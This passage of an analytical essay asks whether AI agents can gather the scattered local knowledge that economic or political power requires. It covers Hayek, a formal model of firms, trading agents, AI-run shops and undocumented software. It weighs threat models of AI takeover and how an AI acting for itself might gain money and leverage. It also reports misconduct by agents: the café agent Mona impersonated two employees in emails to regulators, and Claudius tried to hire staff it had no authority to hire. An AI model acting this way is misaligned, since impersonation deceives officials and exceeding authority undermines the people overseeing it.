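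Search tools also do poorly on rare subjects. Many of them represent questions and documents as lists of numbers and return the closest matches. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes earlier work in which such tools did far worse than plain keyword search on simple questions about named things, and worked mainly for common things that had appeared in their training data. The paper proposes estimating in advance which subjects a tool is likely to miss and correcting for this when building the index. An agent could also run a keyword search, which takes little computation.

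None of this helps with facts that nobody has posted. Maps and satellite images supply some of them. They could show an agent that a town has a water tower and roughly how large it is, but not whether the pump works or who may approve a repair. To learn that, the agent would have to phone someone. It would need to know whom to call and speak their language, and the person would have to be willing to answer truthfully. Short-lived facts, such as which ships are sailing half-empty (Hayek's example), are even harder to get.

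Retrieval therefore answers much of the text claim, which is that human writing leaves out knowledge an actor needs. A model can look up a rare published fact that it failed to memorise. The claim still holds for facts that people never wrote down or never put online, and for cases where an agent is too confident to search.

### Whether obscure places matter for power

Large banks, ministries, ports and listed companies publish a great deal about themselves, and journalists, courts and regulators publish more about them. Most of the world's places are thinly documented, but an actor seeking money or political influence could avoid nearly all of them by choosing well-documented targets. This favours the view that training on human text gives AI enough of the local and practical knowledge that power requires.

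Even famous places have facts that few documents record. Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five training documents linked a question's subject to its answer, the number of documents about the subject alone no longer predicted whether models answered correctly. A model may have been trained on a million pages about Frankfurt and still be unable to name the manager at a Frankfurt bank who can release a blocked payment. If an online staff directory has the answer, the agent can find it there. Otherwise it has to ask someone, as it would in a village.

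Some obscure places also matter. A mine that supplies most of a rare metal may be in a district with hardly any press, and an undersea cable may come ashore near a small town. An actor that wanted to control such a place, rather than buy from it, would need local facts that few people have published. Its opponents could also hide information by moving records back onto paper or meeting where the AI had no informants.

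Sparse documentation is probably a bigger obstacle to holding territory than to gaining influence. A government collecting taxes or putting down a revolt has to deal with every district, including those that little has been written about. But someone who wants to sway a central bank's decision has to understand only one institution, which publishes its rules and the names of its senior staff.

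## Whether a central AI could gather what Hayek said only people on the spot know

Hayek's 1945 essay was a reply to the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued in the 1930s that a planning board could direct a whole economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek was concerned with the knowledge such a board would need about every part of the economy. Some writers now use his essay to argue that no AI could run an economy. Others use it to argue that no AI could take over the world, which is a different claim. An actor that wants to sway one central bank, for example, can study that bank and ignore most of the world.

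### Why Hayek preferred prices to a plan

Hayek counted any decision about how to use resources as planning, so he saw the dispute as only about who should do it. Central planning means directing the whole system by one plan, and competition means "decentralized planning by many separate persons". He thought the better system was the one that made fuller use of what people know, and that which system did so depended on the kind of knowledge. A panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules. But local knowledge, such as which machine is idle or which warehouse has surplus stock, is scattered among people who each have a little of it.

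Hayek argued that a central authority collecting reports from all these people would have to work with statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, even though a decision may depend on those differences. The reports would also go out of date, because economic problems arise only when something changes. He wrote that goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver.

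The person on the spot has the opposite difficulty, since he knows his own surroundings but little about the rest of the economy. He can learn most of what he needs from prices. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises and users economise without having to know why it rose. Some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer and more expensive, so the effect spreads to people who have never thought about tin. Hayek compared people who respond to prices to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He didn't claim that the adjustments were perfect, and he accepted that prices work less well when they are slow to change.

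A language model weakens Hayek's point about statistics because it can read a million reports without first reducing them to a table. But somebody still has to write the reports, and write them in time.

### When a head office should own the cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, put part of Hayek's argument into mathematics. They consider a firm with a headquarters, two local managers and two assets, such as cafés. The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they produce something and divide the proceeds. Ownership matters because an owner who falls out with the others keeps the café, and so has more reason to make the effort.

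The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule under which each party receives the average of what it adds across every possible order of joining. Headquarters and the two managers can join in six orders. A given manager joins last in two of them and completes the group. In one he joins second, after headquarters, and forms a pair with it. In the other three he adds only what he could produce alone, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that two managers can't work together without headquarters. These three contributions therefore have weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 in his share.

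The calculation needs four more quantities:

- *g* is the value that a little more effort by a manager adds when all three parties work together.
- *v* is the value it adds when he works with headquarters and one café.
- λ (at least 1) is the coordination multiplier, the factor by which *v* grows when headquarters directs both cafés together.
- α (between 0 and 1) is local autonomy, the share of *v* that the manager could produce alone with his own café.

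If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager's reward for extra effort is *g*/3 + λ*v*/6. He gets nothing from the cases where he is alone, because he has no café. If the managers own the cafés, the reward is *g*/3 + *v*/6 + α*v*/2. The first reward is larger when

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has more reason to make an effort when it is the owner, so central ownership yields more in total whenever this condition holds. If α is 0.2, for example, the condition requires λ to exceed 1.6. Central ownership can still yield more when λ is below the threshold if headquarters' effort is valuable enough.

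Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's concern by supposing that a café is useless without knowledge of its neighbourhood, and that only the local manager can hold this knowledge. A headquarters that owns both cafés but has fallen out with one manager can then run only the other café, so owning both gives it no extra reason to make an effort. Managers work harder when they own their cafés, because they could still earn something if negotiations with headquarters failed. Local ownership therefore yields more, which is Hayek's conclusion.

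They argue that AI removes the assumption behind this result by making old records searchable, extracting the habits of skilled workers from transcripts and recordings, and finding patterns that no person could list. Headquarters can then acquire the knowledge together with the café, and the comparison of λ with 1 + 3α applies again. In their example, a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but detailed sales data can now give Walmart's headquarters the advantage.

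Headquarters must also be able to digest what it collects. Suppose there are *N* managers with one café each, and headquarters can process only *K* of the cafés in time to coordinate them. If the managers are all alike, central ownership yields more when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With two cafés and the capacity to process both, this condition reduces to the earlier one. With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, the second bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. If headquarters can process five cafés, the condition requires λ to exceed about 2.49, meaning that coordination makes a manager's effort about two and a half times as valuable. If headquarters can process all ten, the threshold halves to about 1.24, even though nothing about the cafés has changed. This condition too is sufficient but not necessary.

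Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no measured values for λ or α, so their formulas show which way AI pushes a firm but not how far. The parties in their model also agree in advance on who owns what, and the law recognises the deal, so headquarters has the standing it needs to own the cafés from the start.

Codified knowledge can also move from the centre to local units. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the paper, points out that a franchise's tacit knowledge is often at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains. The franchise manual already spells out many of the local decisions. A restaurant owner with a capable AI might forecast demand and manage stock well enough to do without the franchiser. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility but expect the centre to keep its advantage where local units depend heavily on one another.

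Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and command economies from a model of a firm. A firm differs greatly from a command economy because it can use market prices. A chain of ten cafés, for example, buys its coffee, ovens and labour at prices set by other people's decisions. A planner who owned everything would have no such prices to consult, as Ludwig von Mises had argued before Hayek wrote.

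### What happened in retailing, and what the centre may still miss

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's most concrete evidence comes from retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a system at headquarters to tell each branch, based on traffic forecasts, when to mix dough, which varieties to favour and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock and in what quantities. The four largest firms' share of US retailing rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The share of US retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017.

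The two chains are good evidence that a head office could replace some local judgement long before language models existed. They were also fairly easy cases, since cookie shops in different towns sell much the same things. The national figures are weaker evidence, because large chains have other advantages, such as buying in bulk, and private investors have spent heavily on merging small firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the pattern consistent with their account and suggest that a better test would be whether decisions move to the centre in firms that adopt AI. They also mention an early trial in which an AI ran a small shop and failed to make a profit.

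Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit several limits. People still read faces and voices better in some situations, and machines do poorly on rare cases, as the tests on long-tail knowledge showed. Distance causes delay, so a rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself, and a trading program does better close to the exchange. Contracts between machines will be incomplete too, which is a reason to let a local machine decide when something unforeseen happens. Competition law, privacy law and professional licensing can each keep decisions decentralized, and people may simply want a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, though they think local decisions may be better in turbulent periods. Hayek would probably have stressed that concession, because he thought adapting to change was the main economic problem in any period.

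How well a simulated planner performs depends heavily on the information it starts with. Fernández Salguero (2026) simulated a whole economy in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* and found that a computer planner came much closer to meeting people's needs than markets did. But in a typical run, about 41% of the industries had no firm in them, and he warns that the design favours the planner, which can use a full table of which industries supply which others while the market's firms cannot. Hayek complained in 1945 that economists who assume such knowledge "assume the problem away".

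### Knowledge that appears only when someone acts

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, partly a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, argues against the idea that AI can codify what local people know. It describes a bank manager who meets a business owner about extending his loan and senses that something is wrong. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and differences from earlier meetings, but she couldn't list these cues. If a bank recorded such meetings to train a model, somebody would have to choose what to record, and might keep the transcript and the outcome of the loan but leave out the handshake. The model would then depend on that person's judgement about what matters.

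The essay concedes that people once said the same about driving, and that cars now drive themselves, but it argues that lending involves human intentions and social meanings, where more computing power wouldn't help. That may be true, but for the question of power, a lender only has to make loans that people mostly repay, even if it can't see what the manager sees. An AI might do that with different evidence, such as the firm's daily bank balances, or it might keep the manager and ask her opinion. An agent that takes part in the meeting can also ask further questions, unlike a model trained on old recordings.

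Cosmos Institute's second point is that facts alone don't prompt anyone to act. In a story it borrows from the economist Israel Kirzner, a mother pays five dollars for a toy to calm her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a plastic container. She had both in her kitchen but hadn't thought to combine them. AI agents showed a similar weakness in LabBench, where they often needed a hint to use what they knew. They may get better at this, and the story gives no reason to think that only humans can notice such an opportunity.

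The most serious objection is that some knowledge doesn't exist until someone takes a risk. Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway, over his colleagues' objections, and people turned out to want it. More survey data would not have helped a planner, because the product itself helped create the demand for it.

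This is a strong objection to an AI that tries to calculate the best use of everything in advance, but a much weaker one to an AI that tries things out. An AI with money could launch ten products, lose on nine and learn from the tenth, as human investors do, although it would have to wait for customers to respond. Besides his hunch, Morita had factories, a brand and enough authority to overrule his own company, and an AI with the same idea would have to get these from somebody.

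*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, extends Hayek's argument from planners to AI developers. It argues that shopkeepers and chefs constantly update what they know, so gathering their knowledge for one central intelligence faces the same difficulty as central planning. It names chess and mathematics as exceptions, because their goals are fixed and easy to state, and nothing relevant is hidden. In other fields, it argues, AI should be brought to the people who have the knowledge, with each organisation training its own version.

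Thinking Machines sells the tools for doing this and writes that "we benefit when our customers leverage their unique advantages". Its commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and companies that sell one model to everyone have the opposite interest. But the remedy partly undermines the premise, because a restaurant that trains a model on its own recipes, orders and corrections codifies some of its local knowledge in a file that can be copied. Whether the knowledge then stays in the restaurant depends more on who owns the file and how well they guard it than on whether the knowledge can be moved.

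### Competing in an economy instead of planning one

An AI does not need to replace markets to gain strategic leverage. On the blog Cafe Hayek, DBx (2026) quotes Thinking Machines' statement and adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can, but even if that is right, an AI could still take part in them. Hayek defined competition as planning by many separate persons, which leaves room for one more planner, and that planner needs only enough information for its own plans. To buy tin, an AI can look up the price like anyone else, and the price already reflects mines and factories it has no information about. Hayek wrote that even a large, highly mechanised plant relies on being able to buy its roof tiles and stationery when it needs them.

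An AI with money and a willing seller could order chips without knowing how to make them, as customers of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (TSMC) already do. The policy writer Dean Ball overlooks this in *2023*, an essay from 2026, when he uses Hayek to argue against fears of an AI takeover. His example is TSMC. Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of what the company knows, and other parts of its knowledge exist only in the collective work of its staff, so no single employee could pass them on. Ball's conclusion that an AI could not easily replicate such a company, however intelligent it was, still seems right.

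Ball's example is a stronger objection to an actor that wants to control TSMC than to one that wants to buy from it. A buyer needs the company's goodwill only until delivery, while an occupier would need thousands of engineers to keep cooperating. The company or its government could also refuse to sell, and knowing the price wouldn't help the buyer then. Prices coordinate people who are free to trade, so an embargo or a blacklist can deprive an actor of most of the knowledge it got through the market.

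Ball also thinks a takeover would require so many steps involving capital, unpredictable systems, hidden facts and human oversight that it would almost certainly fail. A reply titled *what if superintelligence is just weak* objects that an AI only has to do better than the humans opposing it, not know everything. This is the right standard for leverage, since no government or company has the scattered knowledge Hayek described either. But as Lee pointed out, the humans start with most of the resources.

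Market prices make up for some of an ambitious newcomer's ignorance, but they give it no advantage over its rivals, who can see the same prices. The record of AI traders mostly fits this. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 AI agents that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days, and a second group that traded mostly with pretend money. Neither group showed any skill at predicting which way prices would move, and the second lost money. The title of *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) gives a similar result. "Beta" is the return from following the market, and "alpha" is what a trader earns by being better than others.

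*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system's practice account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. But the account also had a bigger fall during that period. It ran on fixed fallback rules, so it is poor evidence about the judgement of language models. The 3,505 agents all used one open Chinese model, and stronger models may do better. Matching the market would be a slow route to power, since an AI earning, say, 7% a year would need about ten years to double its money.

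To do better than that, an AI needs either a useful fact that others lack, as Hayek's shipper had, or more skill at bargaining. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining among 69 of the company's employees. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they might sell or buy. AI agents then negotiated for them without further instructions and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. So a short conversation was enough to obtain some of the private knowledge about wants and prices that Hayek thought a planner could never collect. The interviews also missed some of that knowledge. For example, one employee's agent bought him a duplicate of the snowboard he already owned.

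In a parallel experiment, Anthropic gave some participants a stronger model than others. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. These were colleagues trading spare belongings, with no reason to deceive each other, and professional buyers would presumably watch prices more closely. Still, prices don't remove this advantage, because a used bicycle has no single market price. Many more important deals, such as company takeovers and long-term supply contracts, don't have one either.

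A firm that keeps winning such bargains can turn money into political influence without planning anyone else's production. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect concentrated wealth to increase the capacity for lobbying, and expect companies whose AI systems select and summarise the news to become gatekeepers of public debate. The economist Daron Acemoglu expressed a similar worry in Project Syndicate in 2023 about large technology companies, which centralise information while operating in a market economy. In both accounts, the influence belongs to whoever owns the AI. An AI acting for itself would need a company or a partner to hold the money.

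Hayek's objection applies again as an actor takes over more of the economy. If it owned every tin mine and every factory that used tin, nobody would be left to bid against it, and it would learn nothing new from the price. It would have to collect the facts itself, from people with reasons to hide them. It would probably waste a great deal, though Maoist China's grain seizures show that a state can act on bad information and still take what it wants.

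## Whether AI agents can learn local conditions by working in them

An agent that can't find a local fact in text may still learn it as a new employee would, by working in the place. In *Agents Cross the Hayekian Frontier*, Upadhyaya argues that this ability separates agents from earlier software, which could use only what somebody had spelled out in advance. In one example, a law firm's agent reads past documents and learns which precedents the partners favour and how much risk a client accepts. Upadhyaya compares such an agent to a factory foreman whose knowledge built up over thousands of interactions. The essay offers no measurements, and the comparison is imperfect because a model's weights, unlike a foreman's brain, normally don't change as it works.

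### Ways to keep what a job teaches

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. With a long window, an agent can read a year of orders and staff complaints before deciding what to buy. But the model doesn't retain any of this once it drops out of the window.

An agent can keep facts for longer by writing them to a file, which the scaffolding later loads or lets the agent search. One note is enough to keep a door code for years. The method fails if the agent doesn't recognise that a fact is worth noting, or doesn't look for the note when it's needed.

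Developers can also retrain a model on records of work, as the customer-support assistant's developers did. Retraining works well for habits that recur in thousands of chats but poorly for details such as a door code, because models remember little of what appears in only one or two documents. The improvement also comes only with the next version of the model, although every copy then benefits.

Updating a model's weights during use would come closest to the way people learn, but new learning can overwrite older knowledge, a customer's lie could become part of the model, and each workplace would need its own version of the weights.

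By late 2026, context windows, notes and retraining were all in commercial use. Andon Labs gives AI agents real businesses to run. Lukas Petersson (2026), a co-founder, mentions in his talk *Vending-Bench* that Anthropic had trained some of its models in business skills. Andon Labs' own agents relied on context and notes, and when the company wanted different weights, it switched to another model.

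### A shop in an office

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through a messaging service. Andon Labs' staff charged it by the hour for restocking but answered its questions for free.

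Claudius lost money, but seldom because it had no way to learn the local facts. It sold cans of Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a fridge where employees could get the same drink for free. A customer pointed this out, but Claudius didn't change its approach. Another employee questioned its 25% staff discount, since "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

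Other mistakes began with poor judgement. Someone offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes the next phase, in which the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, and stock records that always showed what each item had cost. It also added an agent to make custom merchandise and a "CEO" agent to supervise Claudius. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

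According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a rule that Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. The company calls such procedures "a kind of institutional memory", but people had noticed the mistakes and written the rule. The CEO agent, which ran on the same model as Claudius, may even have done harm. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Some of the improvement also came from customers beginning to tire of pressing for discounts.

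The remaining failures had various causes. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The law is obscure but published, so the agents could have looked it up. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone, and didn't recognise this.

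### A store and a café with human staff

Andon Labs then gave agents larger businesses to run. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco store and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By August the store had made sales but no profit.

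After 13 days in business, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that it was "learning by doing", for example from suppliers who stopped replying. Its treatment of one employee suggests that the lessons didn't always last. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while the employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The policy was still in Luna's stored memory, but Luna consulted it only after Andon Labs told it to. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. Luna already had the local knowledge it needed, so this was a failure of memory and judgement.

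The company's café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026, run by an agent called Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained permits for outdoor seating. It did much worse at daily operations. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. An Andon Labs employee attributed the mistakes to Mona forgetting earlier orders once they had dropped out of its context window.

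Some of Mona's mistakes came from missing local knowledge. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff explained this, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they said the eggs would probably explode. Only the missing stove was local knowledge, since anyone can read about eggs exploding in ovens. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a delivery that Mona scheduled for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the café was locked and the driver had no code or key. Asking the staff would have prevented this. Mona sometimes learned from the staff. For example, it stopped having sandwiches made in advance after a barista explained that they went bad before anyone bought them.

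The agents' lack of standing explains little of these losses, because Andon Labs signed the leases and, Fortune (2026) reports, formally employs the workers at the San Francisco store. Dealing with officials was harder. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Mona may have expected the regulators to take a message from a person more seriously.

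The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café had taken in more than $5,700 in its first weeks and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, having spent much of the money on one-time setup costs. When Nextgov/FCW's reporter visited, a screen in the café showed a larger starting sum, 300,000 kronor (about $28,000), of which 18,486 remained. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more. Many new cafés with human managers also lose money, so the losses alone don't show how much worse Mona did than a person would have.

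By the time of that visit, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. Gemini had once given a customer a 99% discount. GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate, but it also refused to give anything free to an influencer who claimed to have 17,000 followers and offered publicity in return. The café's behaviour changed because the company changed the model, so the difference is not evidence about whether agents learn from experience.

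Petersson also reports that when the team asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it examined past sales, found none outside those hours, and concluded that they were the best ones, although the café had never been open at any other time. A better memory would not have helped, because an agent can't learn from its own records about what it has never tried. Nobody could know how many people wanted coffee at seven in the morning until the café had opened at seven for a while.

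### A simulated year of business

Andon Labs can run only a few real shops but can repeat a simulation as often as it likes. The original *Vending-Bench* paper (2025) tested agents on a simulated vending machine and found that they often got worse over long runs, even though each task was very simple. In the newer version, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can, and some suppliers try to cheat it.

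Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average final balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra leads the ranking in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with about $15,500. Current models can therefore keep a simple business going for a year, but they earn much less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times the best model's result.

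*MerchantBench* found a similar gap when it compared models with people. It simulates a year of running an online shop, using 98,843 real product records. The best model finished with 27.3% of the human participants' average assets.

These scores combine what a model learned in training with what it learns during the year. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, which surprised Andon Labs until it read that Anthropic had removed some of the training in business skills. Petersson accepts this explanation, though nobody has tested it separately. A researcher would have to compare the same model's decisions in the first and twelfth months to isolate what it learned on the job.

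Petersson says that outside the simulation, AI agents struggled to run real vending machines at first, were workable about six months later, and eventually made the task seem too easy. Much of this fast progress came from new models, better tools and rules written by people, so it reflects how quickly developers learned to build these agents more than what any agent learned by running its own shop.

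### Recording people who already know the job

A developer can record people who already do a job well instead of waiting for an agent to learn it. It can pay professionals for samples of their work, and an employer can log what its staff type and click or ask them to wear cameras. Each kind of record leaves something out. A finished contract doesn't show which clauses the lawyer considered and dropped, a log of clicks doesn't show why a clerk checked one invoice and not another, and a video of someone's hands doesn't show how hard they are gripping.

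People may also withhold or distort what they know when someone is collecting it, often with good reason. At the customer-support company, the assistant learned from the chats of the best workers, who then gained the least from it. Workers could reasonably worry that an employer with a copy of their habits will need them less. The engineer Frederick Taylor, who studied American factories around 1900, complained that workers deliberately worked slowly so that their employers wouldn't find out how fast a job could be done. The Chinese officials whom Farrell and Shalizi describe manipulated the figures their superiors used to judge them.

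Claudius was easy to mislead. One Anthropic employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the CEO agent. Claudius then announced that a human employee had been elected CEO, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). These people were mostly testing the agent or having fun. Someone whose job was at stake would have a stronger motive to deceive it and might do so less obviously.

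Workers can hide what they know more easily in an interview than on the job. A support worker can't hide how she calms angry customers unless she leaves them angry or moves the conversation to an unrecorded phone call. An AI developer also needs only some people to cooperate. If thousands know how to negotiate with suppliers, it can pay the willing ones and ignore the rest. Local facts can be harder to get, because only two people may know which official actually decides on a permit, and both may refuse to tell.

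### How fast each position expects agents to learn

On the situated view, an agent can learn local conditions only as fast as events unfold. Even a more intelligent model needs a year to see how a café's trade changes with the seasons. Better models should make fewer foolish mistakes but still take months or years to match an experienced insider wherever results come slowly or people have to be won over.

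On the sufficiency view, learning will get much faster as models improve. If Yudkowsky is right that a good learner needs little experience, agents should reach an insider's level within days where feedback is quick, and choose useful experiments where it is slow. The agents of 2026 fell well short of this. After about seven months, the café was still struggling. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. Defenders can reply that the models known to have been used at the café were not the strongest of late 2026, and that a poor start doesn't rule out quick improvement.

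The cultural-technology view predicts that agents will gain local knowledge in steps, whenever an organisation collects records, rewrites an agent's instructions or retrains its model. The pace would depend on the organisation's budget and its workers' cooperation. Project Vend fits this prediction fairly well, because people diagnosed and fixed most of the failures.

Researchers could distinguish between these predictions by running a trial in an unfamiliar workplace, keeping the model's weights and instructions fixed, and then repeating it with the next generation of models. If mistakes fell much faster the second time, that would favour the sufficiency view, while a similar pace in both trials would favour the situated view. Mistakes that fell only after people changed the system would favour the cultural-technology view.

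## Undocumented software and office workarounds

The people who build and use computer systems know a good deal about them that they have never written down. An AI agent that works only inside computers can therefore still face the problem of unwritten knowledge, even though everything it deals with is already a file or a program.

### What programmers know about a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up as they work, and that the program text is secondary. He called this understanding a "theory", borrowing the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

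Naur thought that programmers know three things about their program that documents can never fully supply: how it relates to the world, why each part is there, and how to adapt it. Suppose a payroll program adds a day's pay every March for staff whose number begins with 7. Anyone who can read the code can see what that line does. The programmers who wrote it also know that these numbers belong to night workers at one plant, and that the company promised them the extra day to settle a strike. If the plant changes its shifts, they know which other parts of the program to change.

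One of his cases concerned a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. One group had built the compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the full program text, long design notes and access to the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, although the notes discussed at length the features it should have used. The first group saw the mistake at once. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

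Naur said that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results for years, until it needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. He thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and usually advised a new team to discard the old code and start again.

The compiler case shows that good documents were not enough for one capable team. Naur claimed they never could be, because adapting a program requires seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and such resemblances, like those between human faces, can't be reduced to rules. But software now learns to recognise faces from examples, without anyone stating the rules, so Naur's argument doesn't rule out a language model learning to see resemblances in programs. The model would still lack facts such as the strike, which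 aren't in the code.

### An old benefits system and a hospital scanner

In April 2020, as the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. The state's unemployment system was written in it and was more than 40 years old. Congress had just increased benefits and extended them to the self-employed, so states had to change their programs quickly. Naur would expect a program's death to show at that point. But the historian Mar Hicks argued in *Built to Last* (2020) that the old COBOL programs had kept working and that the newer website in front of them had broken down. Hicks blamed years of cuts to the staff who maintained such systems. If Hicks is right, the state's problem was more a loss of people who understood the system than a program no one could read.

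Users have unwritten knowledge of systems too. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Ross Koppel and three colleagues studied five hospitals where nurses had to scan a patient's wristband and the drug before giving it. They found 15 types of workaround. For example, some staff stuck copies of patients' barcodes on carts or doorframes and scanned those instead. Reasons for the workarounds included smudged labels, failing batteries, poor wireless connections and wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked.

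A workaround like this also puts false information into the record. The hospital's database shows that a nurse scanned the patient's wrist, when she actually scanned a cart in the corridor. An agent that learned the ward's routine from the database would learn the official procedure. It might notice that one nurse had apparently scanned patients in two distant rooms within five seconds. But it would probably have to ask her why, and she might not want to admit breaking a rule.

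### Experienced developers with AI tools

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested AI on people who already had a theory of their program. METR, an AI evaluation group, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were open-source (anyone can read the code) and averaged more than a million lines. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

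The researchers measured the effect as

(average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

after adjusting for how hard each task was. The result was +19%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 with it. The plausible range ran from +2% to +39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time. When the study was over, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

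Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. Another was the developers' familiarity with the code, since AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The other three were excessive faith in AI, the size and complexity of the projects, and unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The trial was too small to measure how much each factor contributed. The evidence on unwritten knowledge also comes from reports by the developers, who had been wrong about whether AI was saving them time.

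In August 2025 METR (2026) began a follow-up with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time (range 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero change, and METR itself considers the data weak. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the study for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

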